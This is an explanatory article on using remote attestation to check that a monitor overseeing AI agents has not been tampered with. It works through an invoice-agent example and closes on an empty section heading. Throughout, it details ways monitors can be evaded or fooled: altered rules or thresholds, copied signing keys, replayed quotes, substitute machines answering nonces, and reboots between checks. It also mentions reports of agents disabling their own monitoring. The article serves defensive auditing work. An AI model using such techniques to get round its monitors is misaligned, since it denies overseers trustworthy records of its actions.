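# Remote attestation for AI oversight monitors: checking that the monitor has not been compromised

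## Why a monitor needs checking, and the basic terms

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another program while it runs. Companies that run AI agents (AI models that act by calling software tools) use monitors to record what an agent does, flag suspicious actions and sometimes block them. People who did not see the agent act later judge it by those records. Remote attestation is a procedure that lets a distant party check what hardware and software a machine is running. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which issues technical specifications for the internet, published a general architecture for it in January 2023 as *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. *RFC 9334* lists uses ranging from controlling which devices can join a company network to protecting the controls of a power grid. None of its examples is a monitor for AI agents, but the same parts can be used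 to check one.

Suppose a company runs an agent that handles its suppliers' invoices. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file, query a database or send a message. A monitor on the company's own server sits between the agent and the tools. For each call, it writes and signs a record of the time, the tool, the arguments and the result. At 14:02 on 3 March, the agent reads a file of suppliers' bank details, and the monitor records the call. In early April, an outside auditor receives the March records and has to decide whether to believe them.

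A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one private and one public. Whoever holds the private key can use it to compute a short value, the signature, from a document, and anyone with the public key can check that value against the document. If one character of the document changes, the check fails. So when the check on the 14:02 record succeeds, the auditor learns that something with access to the private key signed exactly this text.

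The auditor cannot tell from a signature which program used the key. The company could have altered the monitor in February to skip calls to one database, then restarted it and let it keep signing with the same key. An administrator could have copied the key to a laptop and signed a record of a call that never happened. In both cases, every signature would still be valid. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) makes the same point about signed records of agent actions. The signature shows that a key held by the running software produced the record, but "it does not prove what the runtime was". The paper compares such records to a logbook that a flight crew writes for itself. A flight recorder is more credible because someone other than the airline built and sealed it.

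An auditor usually cannot inspect a server soon enough to see what it was running at the time in question. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes a case in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia, the agency responsible, received no notice until 10 September, 84 days later. After such a gap, the machine may have new software on it or may no longer exist. Good security practice makes this likely. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from three US agencies for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the operator discards after a task. The auditor therefore needs proof of what the server was running that was gathered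 at the time.

### What a monitor does, and the forms it takes for AI

Runtime monitors predate AI agents. *Code Attestation for Monitor Compromise Detection* (Mifsud, 2025), a bachelor's dissertation, traces the idea to runtime verification, a method of checking a running program against a written specification. Engineers add code, called instrumentation, that captures events such as function calls or changes to a variable and determines which of them reach the monitor. The monitor then compares the sequence of events with the specification. It checks only the run that actually happens, not every possible run, which keeps the method practical for large systems. It also means that the monitor cannot take into account any event the instrumentation misses.

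The simplest form of monitor for AI agents is a rule checker, which compares each action with a written policy. *Tether* (2026) presents one that keeps state, so a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. It has its own policy language and machine-checked verification, and it infers the agent's actions from processes, file use and network calls. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) describes a similar commercial product, which allows an action, holds it for a person's approval or blocks it, and records the decision.

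Other monitors make an estimate instead of looking up a rule. A classifier is a model, often a small one, that gives each input a score. Republic World's *Logging the AI* describes PromptMon, an early-stage open-source library that records the user's prompt, the tools the model tried to use, the arguments, the outputs and the time. PromptMon can also send prompts to a separate classifier, and the security team sets the score that triggers an alert. A language model can monitor more broadly by reading the transcript of an agent's work and judging whether something went wrong. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, which developers often build from their own internal models, are now the main oversight of internally deployed agents.

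A network proxy can log or refuse an agent's requests whatever the agent's own software reports, because the agent's traffic has to pass through it. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include similar advice to route any network access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a supervisor program enforces policies on files and network access, handles the agent's credentials and keeps the log. Real deployments mix these forms, and the monitor in the invoice case could contain any of them.

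What attestation must cover depends on the monitor's form. For a rule checker, it must cover the rules as well as the code, since someone can switch off a check by editing one line of the policy without changing the program. For a classifier, it must include the model's weights and the alert threshold. A language-model monitor depends on its weights and its written instructions, and if the model runs on another machine, that machine needs checking too. A proxy can be uncompromised and still miss all traffic that leaves by another route.

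### Who might want to corrupt it

A monitor is compromised if someone other than the people who rely on it controls its code, configuration, keys or inputs. This definition deliberately includes both a monitor that an intruder has broken into and, from the auditor's perspective, one that the company has quietly changed.

An outside intruder wants to avoid detection. Mifsud notes that security engineers generally count the monitor among the components a system has to trust, and that this makes it a prime target. An attacker with enough privileges on the machine can change the monitor's instructions in memory, disable its checks or interfere with its reporting, while everyone else still believes the monitoring works. The same attacker can interfere with a local integrity checker just as easily, so Mifsud places the check on a separate machine.

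A dishonest operator is harder to guard against. The company in the invoice case owns the server, installs the software, holds the keys and hands over the records. It may have falsely told a regulator that it logs every call, or it may want to make an embarrassing week look ordinary. Sokolov describes the problem with any self-report as "the witness is also the suspect". The operator can also open the case and attach equipment to the chips. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so attestation that withstands an intruder on the network may still fail against the machine's owner.

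An insider can use some of the operator's access without the operator's consent. For example, an administrator who misuses the agent to look up a competitor's prices has a reason to delete the record of it, and may have the password needed to do so. In this case, the operator would also want the monitor checked.

The last possible source of compromise is the monitored agent itself. Reports from 2026, including ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and Abdollahi and colleagues' account of follow-up audits, describe agents that interfered with their monitoring or their logs.

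A defence against one of these parties may not work against another. The Sysdig product keeps a record at the level of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and according to Help Net Security a compromised or rogue agent cannot tamper with it. This is a vendor's claim about the agent, and it does not cover an administrator who can replace the kernel. The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA makes "Validate and Secure Monitors" one of its ten practices. For incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this means operators should have shutdown policies ready for monitor outages or tampering, and should confirm that monitors and logging work before they restart an agent. The practices also advise operators to work with independent external auditors and evaluators to assess the protocols for control, monitoring and incident detection. monika_j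 and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside the developer and test six claims about monitoring, including "The monitors are trusted".

### The cryptographic and hardware terms

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns an input of any length into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives an entirely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Comparing two hashes is therefore enough to check whether a program of many megabytes matches the approved version.

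In attestation, a *measurement* is a hash that a component takes of code, configuration or data, either when the machine loads it or while it runs. The hashes of the monitor's program file and policy file are both measurements. A program could report a false hash of itself, so something else has to take the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the usual solution with a chain in which each component measures the next before starting it: code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel could in turn measure an application.

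Nothing measures the first component in the chain, which is called the *root of trust*. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary of security terms, gives a more specific definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 11889, describing a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". If the root of trust were faulty, all the later measurements would still look normal.

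A *Trusted Platform Module (TPM)* is a chip that stores measurements and signs them. It has a set of registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, and the chip then computes

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m),$$

where $R$ is the register's value, $m$ is the new measurement, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the chip joins the two values end to end. Because every new value depends on the old one, the final value reflects the exact sequence of components that the machine loaded. Malicious software that starts late cannot remove the trace of what loaded before it. On request the TPM signs the current register values, and this signed statement is a *quote*. The TPM does not go and look at the software, however. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to feed it the values, so the chip's signature is worth no more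 than the honesty of whatever did the measuring.

A *nonce* is a random number used only once. Without one, a company could save a quote from a day when the server was in order and present it again after changing the monitor. If the auditor picks a fresh nonce and the TPM includes it in the signed quote, the quote must have been made after the auditor picked the nonce. But a nonce sent in April yields a quote about the server in April, so someone has to send nonces while the agent is working.

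Unlike the TPM, which reports on software without isolating it, a *trusted execution environment (TEE)* sets aside a region of the processor and its memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. The hardware enforces this separation through access checks, memory encryption or both. A TEE can usually also produce a signed statement of what it contains. If the monitor runs inside a TEE, an administrator with full rights over the server's operating system can stop the monitor but cannot rewrite it in memory or read its signing key, as long as the hardware works as its maker promises.

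Early TEEs typically held a single application or part of one. A *confidential VM* holds a whole virtual machine, meaning a simulated computer with its own operating system, and isolates it from the host that runs it. AMD, Intel and Arm each have a version. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that the attestation in Arm's version includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial state, for instance the kernel image and its startup arguments, and measurements that software can add later. An engineer can move an existing monitor into a confidential VM with few changes, but the confidential VM then also contains the kernel and all the other software in the virtual machine.

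The *trusted computing base* is the set of hardware and software that has to work correctly for a security claim to hold. "Trusted" means that the claim depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. If a monitor runs as an ordinary program on the company's server, the set includes the monitor, the operating system, the firmware and any software that hosts the server as a virtual machine. If the same monitor runs in a confidential VM, the set no longer includes the host's operating system, but it still includes the processor, its firmware and the contents of the confidential VM. Engineers try to keep the set small because people have to examine it for faults, and a few thousand lines of code are easier to examine than several million.

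### The roles in the RATS architecture

The IETF's architecture is called RATS, for Remote ATtestation procedureS, and Birkholz and colleagues define its roles by what each one produces and consumes. In the invoice case, the attester is the company's server, or the protected environment on it that holds the monitor. It produces attestation evidence, a set of signed claims about its own state, such as a TPM quote. The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, the measurements that the approved monitor should produce, which might come from the monitor's publisher. The verifier also needs an endorsement, a statement from the chip's maker that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip with certain protections. It then issues an attestation result. The auditor is the relying party, who uses the result to decide whether to accept the month's records. One organisation can hold several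 roles, so the auditor could run the verifier. The company could also run it, but then the auditor would again have to trust the company's word. The order of the messages depends on the design.

### The claim about the monitor and the claim about the agent

Attestation directly supports claims about the monitor, such as that the program running on the company's server at 14:02 on 3 March was the approved monitor with the approved rules. Readers often confuse this with a claim about the agent, such as that it read the file of bank details at 14:02. That second claim comes from the monitor's record. To conclude that the agent took the recorded action, the auditor must also assume that only the approved program could use the signing key, that the program correctly records what reaches it, and that what reaches it is what the agent actually did.

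These premises can fail while the attestation is valid. If an approved monitor has a programming error that makes it write wrong records, its measurement is still correct. Even a monitor without errors records only activity at the level it observes. According to an early Sysdig figure reported by Help Net Security, the kernel registers about seven processes for each action an agent logs. An accurate record of one tool call can therefore omit most of what happened on the machine.

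A compromised monitor can also produce accurate records. If the company altered the monitor only to skip one database, the record of the 14:02 file read may still be accurate. A failed attestation would remove the auditor's reason for believing that record, and for believing that the month's records are complete, but it would not show that the record is false.

Sokolov similarly separates the questions, giving each action one verdict on whether someone authorised it and another on the state of the platform, because even a flawless check of the platform does not show whether the action was authorised. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest, or that software has stayed uncompromised since it was measured.

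The premise about the signing key is the easiest to overlook. If the company attests the server in one procedure and signs the records with an ordinary key from a file on disk, the attestation and the signature can both be valid without being linked to each other. The administrator with the copied key could still forge the 14:02 record. The attestation is evidence about that record only if it covers the key as well as the program.

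## How remote attestation of a monitor works, step by step

In the invoice case, the procedure must start before March, because a quote reflects the server's state only around the time the server produces it. Suppose the auditor hires a testing firm in February to act as verifier. Every hour, the firm will send the company's server a nonce and keep the result, and in April the auditor will read those results alongside the records. A separate software publisher supplies the monitor.

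### From an approved build to a quote

The publisher builds the approved version of the monitor and computes the hashes of its files, which serve as the reference values. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's confidential VMs from the vendor Confidential.ai, explains that expected and actual measurements match only if every component's build is reproducible to the byte. Even a timestamp inside the program file can change the hash. Reproducible builds also let the auditor rebuild the monitor from its source code and confirm that the hash belongs to that code.

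If the company supplies the reference values, it can register the hash of an altered monitor as approved, and every later check will pass. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the whole process loses its integrity if an attacker can modify the verifier's reference values, endorsements or policies.

When the server starts, it measures the monitor while loading it. Birkholz and colleagues divide an attester into a target environment, which is measured, and an attesting environment, which collects claims about the target and signs them. The monitor belongs in the target environment. On a server with a TPM, the attesting environment consists of the chip and the software that feeds it measurements. The two environments need to be isolated from each other so that the target cannot forge claims about itself. A monitor with enough privileges to change the kernel breaks this separation, because anyone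 who takes over the monitor can also take over the part that measures it.

These roles can be confusing because the monitor also watches another program, the agent, and signs its observations. A designer could treat the monitor as another attesting environment with the agent as its target, but something beneath the monitor would still have to measure it.

The register rule from the previous section, new value = H(old value ‖ measurement), combines the measurements into one value. Suppose a monitor consists of a program, a rule file and the weights of a small classifier. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit values and a toy version of H, which joins its two inputs into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The program's measurement is 41, the rule file's is 27 and the weights' is 68. The company then edits one rule so that the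 monitor skips a database, and the rule file's measurement becomes 90.

| Step | Approved monitor | Monitor with one changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Register at start | 00 | 00 |
| Program loads | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Rule file loads | 4127 → 53 | 4190 → 19 |
| Weights load | 5368 → 33 | 1968 → 28 |

The program and the weights are the same in both columns, but the final value is 28 instead of 33. The final value also depends on the loading order, so if the approved weights load before the approved rules, the register ends at 18.

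The final value shows that something differs but not what, so the server also sends a list of the individual measurements, and the verifier recomputes the register from that list. An accurate list of 41, 90 and 68 gives 28 and shows that the rule file is what differs. A false list with 27 in place of 90 gives 33, which does not match the 28 that the TPM signed.

The toy function has a weakness that a real hash function does not. After the changed monitor has brought the register to 28, the company could load a meaningless extra file with the measurement 46. The number 2846 leaves a remainder of 33, so the register would again show the approved value.

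At 14:00 on 3 March, the testing firm sends its nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the register value together, and the server returns the signed result, called a quote, along with the list of measurements.

### How the verifier and the auditor reach a decision

The verifier first has to establish that the signature on the report comes from genuine hardware. For an AMD processor, Asad and colleagues describe how the verifier reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and fetches the matching certificates, which are the endorsement, from AMD. It then checks the chain of certificates up to AMD's root certificate, and then the signature. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during a download.

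A valid signature shows only that a genuine chip produced the report, so the verifier must also check the report's contents. The measurement must match a reference value, the nonce must be the one the verifier sent, the firmware must be recent enough to lack known faults, and debugging must be off. These rules make up the verifier's appraisal policy. According to Birkholz and colleagues, such a policy can require a value to match exactly, fall within a range, belong to a set or agree with another claim. A set is useful during an update, when two versions of the monitor are acceptable for a few days.

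The endorsement does not stop the company from running the approved monitor on one genuine server and the altered monitor on another, then letting the first server answer every nonce. Birkholz and colleagues require attestation evidence to be securely tied to its target environment, so that nobody can present claims from a more trustworthy machine as if they came from the target. The testing firm should therefore expect the key of one particular server, and the records must also be linked to that server.

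The auditor then applies a second policy to the firm's result. It might accept records of routine calls from any hour with a passing result, but demand more for calls that involve bank details. Under the architecture, a relying party does not consider an attester compliant until an authentic result satisfies its policy, so an hour with no result gives the auditor no more reason to accept the records than an hour with a failed one. This matters because the company can always disconnect the server. The IETF working group's charter, included in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, excludes formats for both kinds of policy, so the auditor and the firm have to settle these rules themselves.

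### What a result looks like

A pass or fail result would hide differences that the auditor cares about. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer vocabulary, AR4SI. The verifier gives a number to each of up to eight aspects of the attester: its configuration, executables, file system, hardware, individual identity, memory protection, storage protection and data sources. Each number falls into one of four tiers.

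| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | Example for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier makes no assertion | The quote does not cover the rule file |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect | Only approved files have loaded |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a reservation | An unrecognised file is in memory |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier finds the attester untrustworthy in this aspect | A file that the verifier specifically rejects is in memory |

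The remaining negative numbers are for reasons outside the standard list. When several values fit, the verifier must choose from the worst applicable tier.

The tiers alone are too coarse for judging a monitor. For executables, the value 2 means that only approved programs, scripts and files have loaded during and after boot, while 3 covers only the programs that loaded during boot. Both values are affirming, but a monitor usually starts after boot, so a 3 may not cover it. The auditor should insist on a 2. The edited rule could also be missed, because an unrecognised file in memory has the value 33, which is only a warning. An auditor who tolerates warnings could accept a month of records from a monitor with unknown rules.

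AR4SI is still a draft. The May 2026 version expires on 19 November 2026 unless the working group replaces it, and its security considerations section contains only placeholder text.

Attestation evidence and attestation results can share a common format, defined in the proposed standard *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025). An EAT is a signed set of claims, each with a name and a value. The simplest example in the standard contains a nonce, a device identifier, a manufacturer number, and the name and version of the software. The nonce must have at least 64 bits of randomness so that nobody can guess it and prepare an answer in advance.

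A monitor's token has to include hashes, because the software name is free text and an altered monitor would probably have the same name and version number as the approved one. The token should also include the debug status, because debugging tools can let someone inspect or change a program's memory. EAT makes no claim mandatory, and software that receives a token ignores claims it does not understand unless its application requires them. Lundblade and colleagues provide for profiles, which are documents that set the required claims for one use. The auditor would need a profile that requires measurements of the program, the rules and any model.

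Other drafts on the working group's list cover related parts of the process. CoRIM gives publishers a format for reference values and endorsements, and another draft describes individual measured components within an EAT. A third, EAR, puts the AR4SI values into an EAT along with details of how the verifier reached them, which an auditor would need when reviewing the result later.

### Three ways to show that evidence is fresh

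Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to establish when an attester produced its evidence. One is for the attester to sign a timestamp, which works if the verifier trusts the attester's clock. They noted in 2023 that the only clock in many TEEs was outside the protected region, where the operator could set it. Asad and colleagues list secure timekeeping among the additions to AMD's current processors, so whether this problem applies depends on the hardware.

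With a nonce, only the verifier needs a clock, to record when it sent the nonce.

The third method uses epoch identifiers. A separate service regularly broadcasts a new identifier to everyone, and each attester includes the latest one in its evidence. This suits an organisation with thousands of monitors, since the verifier does not have to track a nonce for each. However, an attacker who delays the broadcasts could get old evidence accepted as current. Signing the identifiers does not prevent this, because a delayed identifier still has a valid signature.

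A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. Suppose the monitor loaded at 06:00 on 1 March. The quote of 14:00 on 3 March then has a new nonce, but the measurement in it is 56 hours old. To limit the age of the measurement as well, the verifier can check that

$$(t_{\text{result}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{evidence}} - t_{\text{measured}}) < \text{limit}.$$

The first bracket comes from the verifier's clock and the second from the attester's, so the verifier has to trust the attester to report the second interval correctly. With a limit of 24 hours, the firm would reject the 14:00 quote, and the company would have to restart or re-measure the monitor at least once a day.

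Most uses of attestation check a machine's current state, for example before letting a laptop onto a network. The auditor in April wants to know what was running at 14:02 on 3 March, and needs results from before and after that minute. Even if the 14:00 and 15:00 quotes show the same approved value, the company could have restarted the server into an altered monitor at 14:01 and back into the approved one before 15:00. The register resets at each boot, so the 15:00 quote would show no trace of the altered monitor. A count of restarts in the evidence would reveal the switch, and EAT has a claim for this.

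### Who carries the messages

Birkholz and colleagues name two patterns after everyday procedures. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the testing firm, receives a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. The company would give the auditor a folder of these results along with the March records. The company could not alter the results, because the firm signed them, but it could leave out the bad ones, so the auditor has to know how many to expect.

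In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the auditor, who forwards it unread to the firm and gets the result back, so the company never handles the result. With nonces, though, the auditor or a service acting for it would have to be online throughout March. Voit and colleagues add that the relying party sees evidence the company may consider private and has to wait for each answer. A verifier with many relying parties may also have to appraise the same evidence repeatedly. In the invoice case, the firm avoids most of these problems because it requests evidence from the server directly every hour and stores the results for the auditor.

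Voit and colleagues also combine the two models. The server keeps its latest result from the verifier. When a relying party sends a new nonce, the attesting environment signs that nonce together with the stored result. The relying party can then check that the result belongs to this machine and see how old it is. If the result is too old or its age is too uncertain, the relying party disregards it. While the agent is working, the database of bank details could act as a relying party in this scheme and refuse any tool call that does not come through a recently attested monitor.

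### Layers and composite devices

The verifier usually receives more than one measurement. In layered attestation, each component measures the next, so the verifier gets a separate set of claims for each measured component, potentially including the monitor. Trust in each component depends on the components loaded before it. If the kernel's measurement does not match the expected value, the verifier can place little trust in the monitor's measurement, because the kernel took it.

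Birkholz and colleagues use the term composite device for a machine whose parts each produce their own evidence. Their example is a large router with several slots. Every slot attests to its own state, but only the main slot can communicate with the verifier, so it collects the others' evidence and adds a description of the whole layout. Without that description, the company could leave a part out and the remaining evidence would still look complete. A monitor that runs partly on a processor and partly on an AI accelerator has the same structure. EAT supports both arrangements through submodules, which place one set of claims, or a whole signed token, inside another.

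### What a TPM, an enclave and a confidential VM each measure

An enclave is a TEE that protects a single process or part of one. Intel's SGX is the best-known example. The three technologies in the table differ in what they measure and whom they keep out.

| | TPM | SGX-style enclave | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the measurement | The boot sequence and any tracked files that load later | The initial code and data of one process | The virtual machine's initial memory and processor state |
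| Easily missed | Files the system does not track | The operating system, and files the process reads later | Anything that loads after boot |
| Can the host's administrator read the monitor's memory? | Yes | No | No |
| Amount of software inside | The whole server | Small | A full operating system |

A TPM can cover the most software, but it doesn't protect that software while it runs. Voit and colleagues recommend that relying parties reject an attester's claim that its memory is hidden if the attester has only a TPM. A TPM covers the monitor's rule file only if someone has configured the operating system to measure it.

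An enclave has a much smaller trusted computing base. Its hardware reports one identity for the exact software build and another for the developer who signed it. A verifier that accepts any build signed by a trusted developer does not have to update its reference values for each release. This is reasonable if the publisher holds the signing key, but if the company holds it, the company can sign an altered monitor. The operating system is outside the enclave and usually supplies the monitor's inputs, so an administrator could withhold or change events before they reach the monitor.

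Asad and colleagues describe how AMD measures a confidential VM at launch. A separate processor on the chip, which the host's software cannot control, builds the VM's memory one page at a time. For each page, it computes a new SHA-384 hash from the previous result and the page's contents hash, address, type and access permissions. This is a more detailed version of the register rule. In a typical setup, the final value covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk (a small set of files the kernel needs to start), the kernel's startup arguments and the initial processor state.

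The launch measurement does not cover file systems that the virtual machine mounts from disk or code that it downloads. If an engineer installs the monitor on an ordinary virtual disk, the measurement can therefore be correct even if the monitor has been altered. One solution is to put the monitor in the initial ramdisk. Another is to include a single hash for the whole disk in the launch measurement and have the kernel check each block against that hash as it reads the block.

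The nonce goes into a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in when it requests a report. The same field can hold a hash of a public key or of a longer document, so engineers can connect the report to the monitor's signing key. AMD also lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance, and the launch fails if the actual measurement differs. Without this option, an altered monitor could write records before a verifier noticed the mismatch.

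### When the monitor is a language model

For a monitor that uses a language model, the measurements have to cover everything that can change its verdicts, starting with the weights. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes, which a server can hash in roughly a minute or less as it loads them. The hash identifies one exact file, so a copy with the numbers rounded to save memory has a different hash. Such a copy may also judge some transcripts differently, so the publisher has to approve each version separately. Adapters, which are small additional weight files that modify a model's behaviour, need their own measurements because the company could otherwise retrain the monitor through an adapter without changing the main file.

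The prompt has a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part is the instructions that tell the model what to look for. These need a reference value, just as a rule file does, because adding a line such as "treat database exports as routine" changes the monitor. The variable part is the transcript of the agent's work. It is new each time, so it cannot have a reference value and belongs in the record instead.

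The alert threshold can matter as much as the weights. If someone changes it from a suspicion score of 0.8 to 0.99, the monitor may raise almost no alerts. The decoding settings, such as the amount of randomness and the maximum answer length, control how the model turns its calculations into text, so they also affect the verdict. The limit on input length is easy to overlook. If the software keeps only the last part of a long transcript, the model never receives the record of what the agent did at the beginning.

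The program that runs the model needs measuring too, because it divides the transcript into the units the model processes and interprets the model's answer. A program that treats every unreadable answer as "no problem" would weaken the monitor without any change to the model.

The measurements can go into a TPM register one after another. In a confidential VM, the monitor's software can instead list them in a document and put the document's hash in the 64-byte field. The second method depends on the software listing the measurements accurately, so the launch measurement has to cover that software.

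Large models usually run on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor. Asad and colleagues place attached devices, main memory and the memory bus outside AMD's basic trust boundary. A quote from the main processor could therefore show that the right program sent the right weights to the accelerator, but not what the accelerator did with them. So the accelerator also has to attest to its own identity and firmware, and the connection between the two chips has to be encrypted. The verifier then treats the server as a composite device. AMD's report also indicates whether Trusted I/O, a feature for bringing devices inside the boundary, is on.

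The auditor may still be unable to reproduce a verdict exactly. Many models generate text partly at random, and accelerators can add numbers in a different order between runs, which slightly changes the result. If the monitor gave the 14:02 call a score of 0.79 and a rerun in April gives 0.81, the difference does not show that anyone tampered with the monitor. The monitor should therefore record each score when it produces it.

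### When the model is behind an outside API

Some monitors send each transcript to a model on another organisation's servers through an application programming interface (API). Attestation of the company's server then covers the program that sends the request, the prompt, the threshold and the name of the requested model, but not the model that answers. The provider could replace the weights under the same name, add its own instructions to the prompt or change the decoding settings without changing the measurements on the company's server.

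In AR4SI, Voit and colleagues rate the sources of an attester's data. They reserve the affirming value for essential data that comes from other attesters with good results of their own. Data from an unattested source receives a warning. A monitor that depends on an unattested API therefore cannot get an affirming result for its data sources, however well the company protects the rest.

The provider can fix this by attesting the server that runs the model. Asad and colleagues describe how to link such an attestation to an encrypted connection. The provider's protected environment generates a key for the connection and puts the key's hash in its attestation report. The monitor checks the report, then checks that the connection uses that key. It now has evidence that its transcript goes to the measured environment and that the answer comes from it. The auditor's verifier would need the provider's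 reference values as well as the publisher's, and the provider would have to measure its weights, settings and accelerators as described above.

If the provider offers no attestation, the auditor has to trust the provider. That may be acceptable when the provider is independent of the company and has no interest in the records. It is harder to accept when the provider and the company are the same organisation, as is likely when an AI developer monitors its agents with its own internal models. In either case, the measured program should accept only the provider's genuine certificate, because the company controls the network around its server and could otherwise redirect requests to a program that always answers "no problem".

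## What a valid attestation proves about a monitor and what it leaves open

Suppose every hourly check in March passed. The testing firm has valid quotes from 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March, and both contain the approved register value. The auditor still needs nine inferences to get from those quotes to the claim that the agent read the file of bank details at 14:02. If any inference fails, the quotes no longer support the record.

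### The chain from a valid quote to a true record

| | What the auditor infers | What supports it | What breaks it | Does attestation establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A genuine chip signed the quote | The chip maker's certificates | An attacker extracts a signing key from a chip | Yes |
| 2 | That chip is in the server that runs the monitor | A trusted party noted which key belongs to which server | Another server answers the nonce | Only if the verifier expects one server's key |
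| 3 | The approved program, rules and model loaded | Measurements that match the reference values | The altered part lies outside the measurement | Yes, for the parts it measures |
| 4 | The report is fresh | The verifier's nonce | Someone replays an old quote | Yes |
| 5 | Only the approved program can use the key that signs the records | The report covers the key, and the key cannot leave the protected environment | Someone copies the key | Only if the report covers the key |
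| 6 | The program has not changed since its measurement | Memory isolation and repeated measurement | Someone rewrites the program in memory | In part |
| 7 | The program has no fault that an attacker can exploit | Code review, testing, formal proof | A crafted input takes over the program | No |
| 8 | The program's inputs are complete and true | A route that the agent cannot avoid, and outside logs to compare | Events that bypass the monitor or never happened | No |
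| 9 | The program judged the agent's action correctly | Tests on known cases | Weak rules or a poor model | No |

Attestation covers inferences 1 to 5 and part of inference 6. For the rest, the auditor depends on code review, the layout of the company's network and tests of the monitor's judgement. If a record contains only the tool call and no verdict, inference 9 is reduced to the claim that the monitor correctly recorded what it received.

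An example with invented numbers shows where better assurance would help most. If the auditor is 99% sure of each of the first six inferences and 90% sure of each of the last three, and the nine are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99⁶ × 0.9³, or about 69%. Perfect hardware and measurement would raise this only to 73%, while raising confidence in the inputs alone from 90% to 99% would raise it to 75%. In practice the inferences are not independent, because a dishonest company could attack several at once.

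Extending attestation further down the chain is hard because its requirements conflict. The verifier needs fresh and comprehensive information about the server, claims with explicit meanings so that it can combine them, and a trustworthy attestation mechanism. But the server's owner needs to be able to limit what the evidence discloses. The company may have good reasons not to show a testing firm everything on its server, and the firm cannot check the parts that are withheld.

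### When another machine answers

The maker's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine chip, but not which machine contains the chip. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno described an attack that exploits this, which he called a cuckoo attack. Malware on a user's computer intercepts the request meant for the computer's own TPM and forwards it to a TPM in a machine the attacker owns. The attacker's machine returns a valid quote, so the user trusts the infected computer.

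The company in the invoice case could use the same method to let an unaltered server answer the nonces meant for its altered one.

Parno used predicate logic to locate the fault. Let C be the user's computer, M the attacker's machine and T the chip inside M. The user knows that C is physically secure, and malware on C reports that T is inside C. The user can then reason that T is in a physically secure computer, so T is trustworthy, and so is C. But T is also in M, which is not physically secure, so T is untrustworthy, and so is C. The contradiction comes from one rule,

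$$\text{CompSaysOn}(c,t) \rightarrow \text{On}(t,c),$$

which accepts whatever computer $c$ reports about the chip $t$ it contains.

Parno showed that cutting the computer's network connection fails as a defence, because attackers can extract the key from a chip they own and build it into the malware, together with the chip's certificate and a list of approved values. The malware can then imitate the chip offline. Timing the answer did not help either, because TPMs of the period took half a second or more to sign, long enough for a signal at the speed of light to circle the earth about four times.

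The remedy is for the verifier to learn which chip is in the machine from a source other than the machine's software. Parno considered a dedicated port connected directly to the chip, and a barcode on the computer's case that encodes a hash of the platform's identity. He assumed that the user could vouch for the computer's physical security. The auditor can't, because the company holds the server and may be cheating, and it could replace a barcode. An engineer from the testing firm could instead read the server's key during installation in February, or an independent hosting provider could confirm it.

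An IETF working group draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026), calls for binding attestation evidence to the specific encrypted connection, so that an attacker cannot present evidence from another connection. It also calls for binding the evidence to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, so that an attacker cannot divert the verifier to a different machine. The draft cites a high-severity vulnerability registered in 2026 as an example of what can happen without the connection binding.

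Haldar, Chandra and Franz described this risk much earlier, in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004). They wrote that attestation must establish a shared secret between the two sides, because otherwise one program could pass the check and another could then carry on the conversation.

A secure connection protects the exchange between the company's server and the testing firm, but the auditor reads the records weeks later and was not part of that exchange. The quote therefore also has to cover the key that signs the records. If the altered server presents a quote from the unaltered one, that quote contains the unaltered server's key, and the altered server's records fail the auditor's check against that key.

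### Changes between the check and the record

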